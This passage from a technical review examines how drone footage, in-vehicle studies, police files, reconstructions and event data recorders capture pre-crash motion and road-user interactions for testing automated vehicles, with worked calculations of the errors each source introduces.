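| Car in traffic | Laser scanner and camera | 5 hours | – | Very bad driving conditions |
| Roadside | Laser scanner | Weeks | Vehicle lights, colours | Heavy rain or snow |
| Roadside | Thermal camera | Weeks | Vehicle lights, colours | Temperatures below freezing |
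| Light aircraft | Colour camera | 2 hours | Vehicle lights, small road users | Heavy rain or snow, night, fog |

The aircraft took 20 images a second, and each pixel covered about 12.5 cm of ground. Software corrected the images for the aircraft's movement and the height of the land to produce a flat, map-like picture. A neural network drew a box around each car and truck, and a tracking program linked each vehicle's boxes across images into a *trajectory*, its path over time. After the network was trained on 1,324 hand-labelled images from the project's own flights, its detection score for trucks rose from 69.9 to 85.5 out of 100, while its score for cars barely changed (89.6 to 90.4). A roadside laser scanner allows a simpler method, because the background stays still. The software removes everything that does not move, groups the remaining points into objects and follows them.

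Each trajectory then has to be placed on a road map, because scenarios such as lane changes are defined by the lanes. If the map and the vehicle positions come from different sources, their errors can add up to roughly the width of a lane, so a car may appear to be in the wrong lane. Eisemann and colleagues therefore derive both the map and the vehicle positions from the same recording.

Small position errors cause much larger errors in braking. Software calculates acceleration from the change in position between images, so suppose it places a car one pixel too far forward in a single image:

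false acceleration = 2 × position error ÷ (time between images)² = 2 × 0.125 m ÷ (0.05 s)² = 100 m/s².

Recorded trajectories can contain spikes of acceleration or braking far beyond what any road car can reach. Analysts smooth the trajectories to remove these spikes, but too much smoothing also flattens real emergency braking. For a camera at a junction, *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) uses two checks to separate real braking from tracking noise. An event must last at least 0.2 seconds, and the deceleration must stay above 0.25 m/s² for a continuous part of it.

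The short field of view of aerial recordings is harder to correct. The highD films cover 400 m of motorway, which a car at 108 km/h crosses in 13 seconds. A lane change fits into that time, but the slow lorry that prompted it may be outside the frame. Flights also end within hours, and a small drone has to land much sooner to change its battery. Aerial recordings supply daytime scenarios in clear weather, so an engineer who wants night, fog or heavy rain needs another source. They also don't show where drivers were looking.

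### Searching for a sequence of tags

Many of the situations that engineers want to test are ordinary manoeuvres, such as turning, overtaking or moving into the gap in front of another car. These manoeuvres don't produce the violent signals that triggers detect. *Scenario mining* means searching recordings for every occurrence of a described situation, violent or not.

One way to extract scenarios from naturalistic recordings is to write a separate algorithm for each manoeuvre. Ali and colleagues wrote one to find turns at junctions in SHRP 2. It combined the car's measured rotation, its GPS heading and the angle between the road before and after the turn, and checked on a digital map that the car had passed a junction. It found over 2.1 million turns. For each turn, the analysts could extract values that police files lack, such as the speed and the highest sideways acceleration.

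de Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, split the task so that each new scenario needs less programming. Their software first attaches tags to every moment of the recording. For the car that carries the sensors, the tags cover speeding up, slowing down or cruising, and keeping or changing lane. For every other vehicle they also cover its position, and whether it is the *leader*, meaning the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane within a set time gap. A map supplies the road type.

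A *cut-in*, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead, then becomes a search for two steps in immediate succession:

1. On a motorway, the recording car keeps its lane while another car changes lane to the left or right.
2. The recording car still keeps its lane, and the other car, still changing lane, is now the leader.

The same tags can be used to find overtaking and many other manoeuvres, and the search also works on tags from a roadside camera. A new scenario needs new programming only if it involves something the tags do not cover. In this first version, the tags' gaps included turns, cyclists and pedestrians.

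The team tested the method on four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, in a car with three radars and a camera. The results were:

| Scenario | Occurred | Found | False finds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 36 | 33 | 3 | 92% | 92% |
| Overtaking before a lane change | 19 | 18 | 0 | 95% | 100% |

*Recall* is the share of real cases that the search found, and *precision* is the share of the cases it found that were real. The test included only 36 cut-ins, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 97 per cent.

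All three false finds came from inaccurate measurements of the lane lines. Of the four missed cases, one happened behind another vehicle, and in the other three the vehicle emerged from the sensors' blind spots beside the car. A car that cuts in from alongside tends to be very close, so the search is likely to miss some of the tightest cut-ins. A distribution of gaps calculated from the remaining cases will therefore make cut-ins look safer than they are.

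#### Searching in plain language

Automated test vehicles record far more data than SHRP 2 cars did. A single vehicle can generate terabytes an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), which also describes a rapid shift from hand-written search rules to searches in ordinary language. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) provides a benchmark for such searches, with 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds each and 10,000 descriptions of situations to find. In its best method, a language model translates a description into a short program that combines 28 ready-made functions, such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The program then runs on the trajectories of all road users in the recording.

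This method scored 64.8 out of 100 for picking out the right road users at the right times when it used trajectories that people had annotated, and 50.1 when it used automatically tracked ones, so tracking errors lowered the score by about 15 points. Most of the remaining loss came from translating descriptions into programs. The team used language models from early 2025 for this step, so newer models would probably do better. But no model could have handled descriptions that depended on weather or light, because none of the 28 functions covered them. When the team used a language model to write the benchmark, the model often reversed relationships, so that a request for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles.

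Davidson and colleagues also cut off all trajectories at 50 m from the test vehicle, since current tracking is poor beyond that. Two cars driving towards each other at 50 km/h each would close that distance in 1.8 seconds. In the left-turn crash of the previous section, where the turning car started from rest, the oncoming car was 44 m away when the turn began, so a recording with this cutoff would barely include the start of the manoeuvre.

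A search can only return situations that someone thought to describe. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) instead presents a model that learns to group similar recordings without hand-written categories. The groups can reveal unexpected situations, but an engineer still has to work out what the recordings in each group have in common.

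### Fitting a distribution to the cases found

An engineer can replay each found case unchanged, or turn the cases into a logical scenario to test other versions. Six invented cut-ins illustrate the second approach. The gap and relative speed are taken when the other car crosses the lane line, and a negative relative speed means that car is slower than the one behind it. The duration covers the whole lane change.

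| Case | Gap (m) | Relative speed (m/s) | Duration (s) | TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +4 | 3.5 | – |
| B | 14 | +3 | 4.0 | – |
| C | 20 | +1 | 4.5 | – |
| D | 28 | −1 | 5.0 | 28 |
| E | 36 | −3 | 5.5 | 12 |
| F | 48 | −4 | 6.5 | 12 |

The logical scenario has a gap of 10 to 48 m, a relative speed of −4 to +4 m/s and a duration of 3.5 to 6.5 s. In this sample, drivers move into a small gap only when they are pulling away, and slower drivers leave more room.

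If the engineer ignores this link between gap and speed difference and draws them separately, 4 of the 36 possible pairs have a TTC below five seconds. The shortest is 2.5 seconds, from a 10 m gap and a speed difference of −4 m/s. About 11 per cent of the simulated cut-ins would be urgent, although the shortest TTC in the sample is 12 seconds. The extra cases may help an engineer who is looking for faults, but they would greatly inflate an estimate of how often a safety system has to intervene.

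A *joint distribution* keeps the link between values because it gives the probability of each combination. One way to sample from it is to pick a recorded case at random and shift all its values slightly. Starting from case E, this might give a gap of 33 m, a relative speed of −3.4 m/s and a duration of 5.2 s. The TTC is 33 ÷ 3.4 = 9.7 seconds. If the car crosses the line halfway through the manoeuvre, its sideways movement is visible to the automated vehicle for 2.6 seconds before the crossing, compared with 1.75 seconds in case A.

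de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, applied this idea to 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a set route, which contained 289 cut-ins and 1,150 cases of a lead vehicle slowing down. Three numbers per cut-in seemed too crude to them, since real cars do not change lane at constant speed. They described each cut-in with 103 numbers, mainly the other car's speed and sideways position at 50 moments. No one can estimate a joint distribution of 103 quantities from 289 cases. They therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation, and kept three patterns for cut-ins and four for slowing vehicles. New scenarios are random shifts of recorded cases along these patterns, a method known as kernel density estimation.

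To compare methods, they held back a fifth of the cases and calculated how far the generated scenarios were from them, with a penalty for staying too close to the cases used for fitting. Lower scores are better:

| Parameters | Treatment | Lead vehicle slows | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns found from the data | Joint | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Patterns found from the data | Independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
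| Four or five chosen by hand | Joint | 2.65 | 1.70 |
| Four or five chosen by hand | Independent | 2.31 | 1.67 |

The choice of parameters made more difference than the choice between joint and independent sampling. Joint sampling clearly helped only for slowing vehicles described by patterns from the data. This result supports joint distributions less strongly than the invented cut-ins do, but the score mostly reflects common cases, whereas errors from assuming independence matter most in rare combinations. Sampling the patterns independently worked well for cut-ins, but the decomposition removes simple correlations between patterns, so this result does not justify treating a measured gap and a measured speed as unrelated.

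Fitting methods cannot make up for events missing from the recordings. In the average case from these 63 hours, the lead vehicle slowed at 0.4 m/s² at first and 0.8 m/s² at the end, far more gently than in an emergency stop. Engineers can sample the harder cases more often and then weight the results to correct for this, so that a case drawn ten times too often counts a tenth as much. de Gelder and colleagues warn that even oversampling is unlikely to produce a reckless cut-in or an emergency stop if the data contain none.

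### Recordings from commercial and automated fleets

The obvious remedy is to record more driving, and companies that already have devices in their vehicles can do this far faster than a research study can recruit drivers. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,090 verified crashes recorded between 2020 and 2025 by devices in 73,010 US commercial vehicles, ranging from cars to heavy trucks. That is about twenty times as many crashes as Hankey's team found in SHRP 2. The dataset also contains about 158,000 non-crash events, including near-misses, potholes and drivers hitching trailers.

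The procedure resembles that of SHRP 2, except that machine learning models sort the clips before people review them. The device saves a 16-second clip when acceleration crosses a threshold, and after the sorting, three people with access to the video agree on a label. A separate test shows why the sorting is necessary. Over 48 hours in February 2026, about 123,000 vehicles produced 735,000 harsh events, of which reviewers confirmed 143 as crashes. To catch 108 of these crashes, a rule based only on peak acceleration raised 780 false alarms, while the best-trained version of one neural network raised 10. The true recall of both may be lower, because reviewers checked only the 1,000 events that the trained models had scored highest, so the 143 exclude any crash that every model missed.

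SHRP 2 kept whole trips by volunteers who answered questionnaires and took vision tests. VZCrash covers people driving for work and contains only the moments when a trigger fired, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a situation occurs without a harsh event. Its public files hold acceleration and rotation 100 times a second and speed once a second, but leave out the video for privacy reasons. They also lack the positions of other road users, so an engineer can learn how hard a truck braked before it was hit but cannot reconstruct the cut-in that made it brake. The impacts are not yet labeled by direction or severity.

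Recordings from automated test vehicles have the opposite strengths. The 1,000 in *RefAV* cover the surroundings in every direction, with laser scans, seven cameras and detailed maps, but total only about five hours. Davidson and colleagues note that the recordings were originally made to train perception software, so they lack useful details such as the state of traffic lights. An automated car's own path also doesn't show how a human would have driven, although the paths of the people around it do.

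## Judging what each source shows of how road users interact

Road users interact when each responds to what the others do. A scenario with the right speeds may still be a poor test if it leaves out a road user or whatever a driver was responding to. In a hypothetical motorway crash, a car moves from the right-hand lane into a short gap in the middle lane. The driver behind the gap brakes hard and avoids the car, but a third car, following closely, runs into the braking one. The car that cut in is undamaged and drives on, so a scenario based on the crash could leave it out.

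The table compares what five kinds of record would contain, assuming that the in-vehicle study's recording equipment was in the rear car.

| Source | Who is present | What each did, and when | What each driver saw | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | Middle and rear car; the cutting-in car only if someone mentions it | Codes for manoeuvres and errors; no motion | Only what drivers and witnesses state | The officer's judgement of who made an error |
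| Reconstruction in the Pre-Crash Matrix | Middle and rear car | Calculated paths for up to five seconds | Obstacles to sight, but not where anyone looked | The middle car's braking, without its cause |
| EDR file | The car that carries the device | That car's speed, pedals and sideways acceleration for the last 5 to 10 seconds | Nothing | That car's braking, without its cause |
| In-vehicle study | Rear car, and vehicles within range of its sensors | The rear car's whole trip; distance and speed of the car ahead | Where the rear driver looked | The rear driver's response, and the middle car's braking |
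| Drone recording | All three cars and the traffic around them, within the frame | Every path | Nothing | Visible in the motion, but not any signal between drivers |

### Why crash files leave people out

Police officers record a crash largely in terms of who did something wrong. Bäumler, Lehmann and Prokop explain in *Generating Representative Test Scenarios* that police in Germany can assign each party up to three behavioural errors, such as ignoring right of way or choosing the wrong speed. In the motorway crash, an officer would probably write that the rear driver followed too closely, which is true but doesn't explain why the middle car braked.

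Statements fill only part of the gap. A rear driver who was looking at a phone cannot describe the two seconds before the impact and has a reason to hide the phone use. The middle driver will probably mention the car that cut in, but that car's driver may have driven on, unaware of the crash, and never given a statement.

A reconstruction inherits these gaps, and the Pre-Crash Matrix also holds at most two participants. *A Joint Approach Towards Data-Driven Virtual Testing for Automated Driving* (Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues, 2023) reports that GIDAS and TASC, another database of reconstructed crashes, are likewise restricted to the vehicles directly involved. The Pre-Crash Matrix can include a hedge at a junction as an obstacle to sight, but it has no path for a moving lorry that hid one car from the other.

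This limit affects the two possible tests differently. If an automated vehicle replaces the middle car, it has an empty road ahead and no reason to brake, so the file no longer produces a conflict. If it replaces the rear car, the test still works but gives less warning than the real situation did. Suppose the cutting-in car began changing lanes 1.5 seconds before the middle car braked. At 30 m/s, the automated vehicle would cover 45 m in that time. A system that could notice the cut-in and slow early would have no cut-in to notice in the simulation, so the results would understate its benefit.

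An EDR records only its own car. If investigators have the files of both colliding cars, they can work back from impact, when the gap was zero, to find the gap at earlier moments. If the rear car covered 55 m in the last two seconds and the middle car 41 m, the gap two seconds before the crash was 14 m. But Wu found files for both vehicles in only 113 of 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS. The cutting-in car hit nothing, so it has no crash file.

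Wu concluded that existing data are not reliable enough to model lane changes or interactions among several road users, and generated only rear-end scenarios with motion along the lane. These scenarios may be enough to estimate the effect of emergency braking, since the brakes respond to the car ahead regardless of why its driver slows. They are much less adequate for testing an automated vehicle that is supposed to anticipate other drivers.

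### What in-vehicle and drone recordings add

What an in-vehicle recording captures depends on which car carried the equipment. Suppose one car cuts in front of another, which a third car then hits from behind. If the middle car had the SHRP 2 equipment, its forward radar would track the cutting-in car, but the rear car would appear only on the rear video. If the rear car had the equipment, the middle car might block its view of the cut-in. If the cutting-in car had it, the driver might not brake or swerve hard enough to set off any trigger, so the crash behind could go unnoticed.

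Researchers have recently made these events easier to use by reconstructing the vehicles' paths from above. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) uses reconstructions of SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes that give positions ten times a second for 15 seconds before impact. This is three times as long as a Pre-Crash Matrix file, and often long enough to include the manoeuvre that started the conflict. The reconstructions still include only what the car's sensors detected.

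A drone films all the cars in its frame, but only from outside. Bäumler and colleagues recorded more than 27 hours of video at two junctions without traffic lights in Dresden. They note that the video doesn't show whether a driver had been drinking or was tired, and rarely shows whether something blocked a driver's view. Two drivers may also agree that the one without priority goes first, which looks from above like a right-of-way error.

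To address this, the researchers had the drone pilot watch the traffic as well as the aircraft. Using a phone app, the pilot marked moments when one road user reacted, or should have reacted, to another. For each moment, the pilot could record up to three errors, from 11 categories based on those the police use, and one cause, such as a blocked view. The marks are time-stamped, so analysts can match them to conflicts later found in the video. They provide some of the context that a trajectory lacks, but they depend on the quick judgement of one person, who cannot detect alcohol or fatigue either.

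Every recording also misses some areas, and a simulator may treat an unseen stretch of road as empty. The project described by Eisemann and colleagues therefore marks these areas in the data, whether they lie outside a camera's frame, beyond a sensor's range or behind a vehicle.

### Where drivers looked before rear-end crashes

Crash databases don't record where drivers looked before impact. Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, used the SHRP 2 face videos to study rear-end crashes and near-crashes. They charted where each driver looked during the 12 seconds before the crash, or before the lowest time to collision in a near-crash. For comparison, they used random moments of driving and ordinary moments matched to the drivers who crashed or nearly crashed.

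Only four drivers in the crashes, or 9 per cent, watched the road ahead for the whole 12 seconds. The figure for matched ordinary driving was 12 per cent, so drivers normally look away at some point. The crashes differed in when drivers looked away. Victor and colleagues found that looking away was most strongly linked to crashes and near-crashes from three seconds to one second before the crash or lowest TTC. A driver who looked away throughout those two seconds had 5.9 times the odds of a crash or near-crash, compared with one who looked ahead throughout. Adding earlier glances to the model did not improve it enough to justify the extra variables.

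According to Victor and colleagues, the driver in a typical rear-end crash looked away just before the gap to the car in front began to shrink and looked back when a collision was already unavoidable. In a smaller group of crashes, the driver looked away when the gap was already shrinking, often because poor visibility made this hard to notice.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the driver behind looks away for 1.5 seconds just as the car in front starts to brake at 5 m/s². When the driver looks back, the gap has shrunk by 5.6 m and the closing speed is 7.5 m/s.

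- If the gap was 20 m, the TTC is now 14.4 ÷ 7.5 = 1.9 s. After another second to react, only 4.4 m remain, and the cars collide.
- If the gap was 50 m, the TTC is 44.4 ÷ 7.5 = 5.9 s. With the same reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², the driver stops about 11 m short.

In the SHRP 2 sample, drivers who looked away almost never crashed if they were more than two seconds behind the vehicle ahead when their last glance away began.

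#### Short glances and the two-second limit

These results qualify an earlier finding from the 100-Car study, a forerunner of SHRP 2. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, by Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, concluded that glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Guidelines for in-car screens use the same limit. Victor and colleagues also found about twice the odds when drivers' eyes were off the road for a long total time, but in most of their crashes the driver's glance had lasted less than two seconds.

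Both findings can be true because short glances are so common. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 10,000 short glances ends in a crash, and 4 in 10,000 long ones. If drivers make 100,000 short glances and 2,000 long ones, the short glances lead to ten crashes and the long ones to about one. A simulation in which the human driver makes only long glances would leave out most of these crashes. The driver model needs a distribution of all glances, combined with a distribution of how quickly the gap closes.

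Texting multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 5.6, while talking on a phone reduced them to a tenth, and none of the crashes happened during a call. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers on a call looked more at mirrors and windows and less at other objects, so their eyes were more often near the road when the car in front braked. Talking may not reduce the odds at junctions, where a driver has to notice signals and plan. A crash file that records only "using a phone" does not distinguish texting from talking, which had opposite effects on the odds.

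The videos also showed the importance of a third road user. A traffic queue often built up ahead of the lead car, and the lead car hid it from the driver behind, who judged it safe to look away when the danger was already there. Like the cutting-in car in the invented crash, the queue touched neither vehicle, and a file covering only the two that collided would omit it.

Victor and colleagues had a small sample, drawn when the SHRP 2 files were only 20 to 30 per cent complete. Its crashes were mild, with no Delta-v above about 8 m/s, so the pattern may differ in fatal crashes. The sample covers only rear-end events, so it does not show what drivers look at before a cut-in or a left turn.

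### Crashes recorded on video

Video of a crash shows both the collision and the traffic around it. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) uses CIMSS-TA, a Chinese collection that Central South University started in 2017. Each case has complete video from a surveillance camera or a dashcam. Zhou selected 143 crashes between two passenger cars from 2017 to 2023.

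The analyst estimates a car's speed from video by counting the frames it takes to pass between two points a known distance apart. If a car covers 15 m in 18 frames at 25 frames per second, it travels at 15 ÷ (18 × 0.04) = 20.8 m/s. PC-Crash, the program used for German reconstructions, then calculates the rest of the motion. Unlike an expert who has only skid marks and statements, the analyst can see who was there and in what order they acted.

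Dashcam video needs an extra step because the camera moves. *Vehicle-Human Interactive Behaviors in Emergency* (2020) describes one method. An operator chooses one frame, often the last, as a reference and marks the four corners of a rectangular object in it. Software then adjusts the other frames to the same viewpoint, so the paths of the vehicle and the pedestrian appear against a fixed background.

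Drones can also record crashes if researchers film a crash-prone site for long enough. For *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), a team filmed 400 m of a busy merging section in Nanjing from 7:30 to 9:30 every working morning for a year and recorded 50 crashes. The videos also show drivers changing lanes to get past each crash. Automated vehicles will have to deal with such drivers, but ordinary crash files don't describe them.

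These collections contain only crashes that happened in front of a camera, and they rarely show the drivers' eyes. Their main advantage, the record of the surroundings, can also be lost when crashes are turned into scenarios. Zhou took the most common condition in nearly every category, which led to a dry, straight road in clear daylight with nothing blocking the view, although something had blocked the view in 32 of the 143 crashes. The 60,480 concrete scenarios vary only the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the acceleration of the car in front, so they do not test the automated vehicle in the varied surroundings that the videos captured.

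### Models of how an interaction ends in a crash

The event sequences of Song and colleagues show who acted first, but not how long the other driver had to respond. The same is true of the earlier sequences in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which come from California crash reports.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, add timing. They divide a crash into intention formation, risk awareness, emergency response and collision, and find these stages in the SHRP 2 reconstructions with a fixed rule:

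1. Risk awareness begins when the TTC or the distance becomes small enough, or the closing speed high enough.
2. Emergency response begins when stricter limits are passed and the vehicle brakes, or when it brakes very hard.
3. The collision begins when the outlines of the two vehicles practically touch.

CrashSim looks for a real crash that resembles an ordinary recorded scene and uses its motion and timing to guide the generated vehicles. Emergency response made up 32 per cent of the process in real crashes, 22 per cent in the generated ones, and 12 per cent in those generated without the retrieved crashes. The crash records therefore closed about half of the gap between generated and real crashes. In scenarios from two competing generators, the other vehicle was mostly still accelerating as it approached the automated vehicle, whereas real drivers tended to brake.

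The evidence for the emergency stage is reasonable, because the rule relies on braking that appears in the data. The evidence for risk awareness is weak, because the rule uses no information about what the driver saw. It would count a driver as aware even if they were looking at a phone while the gap closed, which the glance study found is how rear-end crashes typically happen. For drivers of SHRP 2 cars, researchers could check the label against the face video. The comparison with real crashes is also partly circular, since CrashSim steers its vehicles towards the timings that the rule then measures. CrashSim also guides only one vehicle towards the collision. The others just have to stay on the road and avoid unintended crashes, so it gives no specific role to a hidden queue or a car that cuts in and drives away.

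Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, use data that show even less about how road users interact. Despite the title, their experiments contain no recorded crashes. For motorways, they took cars changing lanes in highD and paired them with nearby vehicles from other moments in the recording, so that the two appeared to collide. For junctions, they ran a traffic model in simulation until vehicles crashed. Each method supplied 7,000 dangerous states for each of three collision types.

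The two drivers in each motorway pair were not there at the same time, so neither responded to the other. The model learns from seven numbers describing the two vehicles' positions, headings and speeds at one instant. It can produce collisions of a chosen type more often. Lu and colleagues raised the rate of left and right sideswipes from about 1 per cent of runs to between 11 and 15 per cent. This helps to find faults, but it provides no evidence about how people behave before they crash.

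The time-to-collision (TTC) values in *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, come from paths generated from written crash reports. A better check is possible when some of the motion was measured. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025) used AI agents to reconstruct 277 crashes from the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) in which the lead vehicle was slowing. For crashes of this type, event data recorder (EDR) files can show when a driver braked, but not what the driver had noticed.

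## Judging the recorded motion in the last seconds before a crash

Emergency braking systems act in the last seconds before an impact, so simulating them requires the speed of each car throughout that time. The Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM), EDR files and SHRP 2 all contain such speeds, but they were obtained in different ways. *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) uses all three sources to study rear-end crashes. The sources compare as follows for these crashes.

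| | Reconstruction (PCM) | EDR file (CISS) | In-vehicle recording (SHRP 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the speed | An expert's calculation | Measurement in the car | Measurement in the car |
| Values per second | 100 | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Time before impact | Up to 5 s | Usually 5 s | The whole trip |
| Speed of the other car | Also calculated | Known only if that car's file is available too | Derived from video, for 37 crashes |

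If the expert assumed that a car slowed at a constant rate, the starting speed and that rate determine all 500 speeds that the PCM gives for the car over five seconds, so the PCM may be less precise than it looks. An EDR file with two values a second contains only about ten speeds, but the device measured all of them.

### Speeds that the expert had to assume

Damage and final positions reveal much more about the impact than about the approach. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2023) write in *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* that a reconstruction may give a reasonably accurate change of speed during the crash, but that the reconstructed motion before the crash depends on the expert's decisions and the software. Without evidence of how the lead car moved, experts usually assume constant acceleration or deceleration.

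Such assumptions are clearly visible in the data. The 2024 study pooled about 900 rear-end crashes, nearly all of them from the PCM. In about 135 of these crashes (15 per cent), the following car was travelling at exactly 50 km/h five seconds before impact. Real drivers' speeds do not cluster at one exact value. Wu and colleagues suggest that experts filled in 50 km/h, the usual limit in German towns, where they had no better information.

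The speed limit is an especially poor guess at a car's speed before a severe crash. CASR, a road-safety research centre at the University of Adelaide, studied EDR files that police in Victoria, Australia, had downloaded from crashed cars. Almost half of the striking cars in fatal crashes were speeding, many by more than 50 km/h. The share among all crashes is probably lower, since police investigate the worst ones most thoroughly, but those are also the crashes where a safety system can help most.

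A calculation shows the effect of a wrong speed. Suppose a car's recorded speed is 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and simulated emergency braking slows it at 8 m/s².

Stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9² ÷ 16 = 12.1 m.

If braking starts 12.1 m from a stationary obstacle, the car just stops in time. Suppose the real car was travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and braking starts at the same point.

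Impact speed = √(16.7² − 2 × 8 × 12.1) = 9.2 m/s, or about 33 km/h.

| True speed | Outcome when the brake starts 12.1 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Stops at the obstacle |
| 55 km/h | Impact at 23 km/h |
| 60 km/h | Impact at 33 km/h |
| 70 km/h | Impact at 49 km/h |

If the recorded speed is only 5 km/h too low, a car that appears to stop in time would actually hit at 23 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The analyst would count this crash as avoided and overstate the benefit of the system.

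The error has a smaller effect if the system starts braking at a fixed time to collision instead of a fixed distance. With a threshold of one second, the car at 50 km/h starts braking 13.9 m from the obstacle and stops with 1.8 m to spare. The car at 60 km/h starts braking 16.7 m away and hits the obstacle at 12 km/h. The same error in the file can matter more for one safety system than for another, which makes it hard to correct afterwards.

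A wrong starting speed also distorts the reconstruction of the driver's behaviour. The expert derives the impact speed from separate evidence and has to fit the braking between the two speeds. If a car braked at 7 m/s² and struck at 10 m/s, its driver had braked for 0.6 seconds from 50 km/h, or for 1.0 second from 60 km/h. If the true starting speed was 60 km/h, an analyst who used 50 km/h would place the driver's reaction 0.4 seconds too late and carry that error into any model of driver reactions built on the file.

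In the doctoral thesis, Wu considers the PCM especially uncertain for hard braking and evasive manoeuvres. Wu therefore took only a few summary values from each reconstruction, such as each car's strongest deceleration, and left out the detailed changes in speed. However, one of those values was the following car's starting speed, which experts had often assumed. To limit the effect of these assumptions, the 2024 study weighted the cases to match speeds that recorders had measured.

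### What an event data recorder measures

US rules do not require carmakers to install EDRs, but they specify what an installed EDR must store. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), every EDR must store the speed, the position of the throttle or accelerator pedal, and whether the brake is on in the period before the crash. Engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering are optional.

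The EDR keeps overwriting a temporary memory and saves its contents only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys or the impact passes a set threshold. A collision with a pedestrian may be too light to trigger either condition. Some groups commenting on the rule asked NHTSA to revise the threshold so that EDRs would cover such crashes.

Most current cars need to store only two speed values a second, which leaves the driver's braking ambiguous. Suppose a file shows 20 m/s and, half a second later, 18.25 m/s. The driver may have braked at 3.5 m/s² for the whole half-second, or at 7 m/s² for the second half of it. The car stores the brake signal just as rarely, so that signal doesn't show which happened, and it misses any braking that starts and ends between two samples.

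The moment of impact is uncertain too. *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data* (Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe, 2022) puts the uncertainty at 0.2 to 1 second, depending on the sampling rate. The US rule allows slightly more, since a value labelled as one second before impact may come from any time between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact itself.

Timing errors matter most when an investigator combines the files of both cars to work out the gap between them. In the previous section's example, this method gave a gap of 14 m, with the rear car travelling at 27.5 m/s. If the timing in that car's file is off by 0.2 seconds, its calculated position is off by 5.5 m, and the true gap could be anywhere from 8.5 to 19.5 m.

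#### How accurate the measured speed is

The recorded speeds are fairly accurate when the car is not braking. *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS Crash Tests* (2024) compares recorders from 15 brands with reference instruments in frontal tests that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, ran at 56 and 64 km/h. The recorded speeds were within 4 per cent of the reference speeds, or about 2 km/h at 50 km/h. Delta-v was also accurate when 40 per cent of the car's width hit the barrier, but it varied much more when only 25 per cent did.

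Cars in these tests reach the barrier without braking, whereas many real drivers brake before a crash. *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature* concludes from the published validation studies that recorders measure wheel rotation accurately but tend to report a speed below the car's true speed. This is mainly because wheels slip under braking and cars slide sideways.

This distorts the start of braking most. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 7 m/s², and its wheels turn 10 per cent too slowly for its speed. After half a second the car is travelling at 16.5 m/s, but the recorded speed is about 14.9 m/s. The driver appears to have braked at about 10 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. Unless the analyst corrects for slip, the simulated driver will brake harder than the real one did.

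#### Checking reconstructions against recorders and video

Researchers have also used EDR files to check the reconstructions in CISS. *Comparison of Rear Impact Crash Reconstructions to Event Data Recorders* (2022) compares the Delta-v that investigators calculated for cars struck from behind with the Delta-v each car recorded. *Frontal Crash Reconstruction Compared to Event Data Recorders* (2023) compares the injury risks derived from the two kinds of Delta-v in frontal crashes.

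When both cars in a collision have recorders, the two records can also be checked against each other. *Comparing Event Data Recorder Data (EDR) in Front/Rear Collisions* (2024) uses 189 collisions in which both cars recorded a change of speed. Colliding cars push on each other with equal force, so the lighter one must change speed more, by the ratio of their masses. If the two records don't fit this ratio, at least one is wrong.

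All three studies concern Delta-v, the change in velocity during the impact. A reconstruction could have the right Delta-v and still have the wrong speed three seconds earlier. Researchers can use video to check the motion before the impact. *Verification and Complement of EDR Speed Data* reports that speeds estimated from dashcam footage of real collisions closely matched those in the EDR.

This result supports using crash videos as a source of speeds, although the estimates are coarse. In the earlier example, a car covered 15 m in 18 frames, which gives a speed of 20.8 m/s. Miscounting by one frame would give 19.7 or 22.1 m/s, an error of about 6 per cent. The speed is also an average over 0.7 seconds, so it does not show any braking that began during that time.

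Investigators rarely have the recorder files of every car in a crash, and the accuracy of a reconstruction can depend on which cars' files they have. *Evaluation of Event Data Recorder Based on Crash Tests* describes attempts to reconstruct staged rear-end collisions among three cars. Files from the leading and middle cars were valuable, and the reconstruction was very accurate when a recorder had stored two impacts and the time between them. It was not very accurate when the only file came from the following car.

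### The delayed US rule on longer recordings

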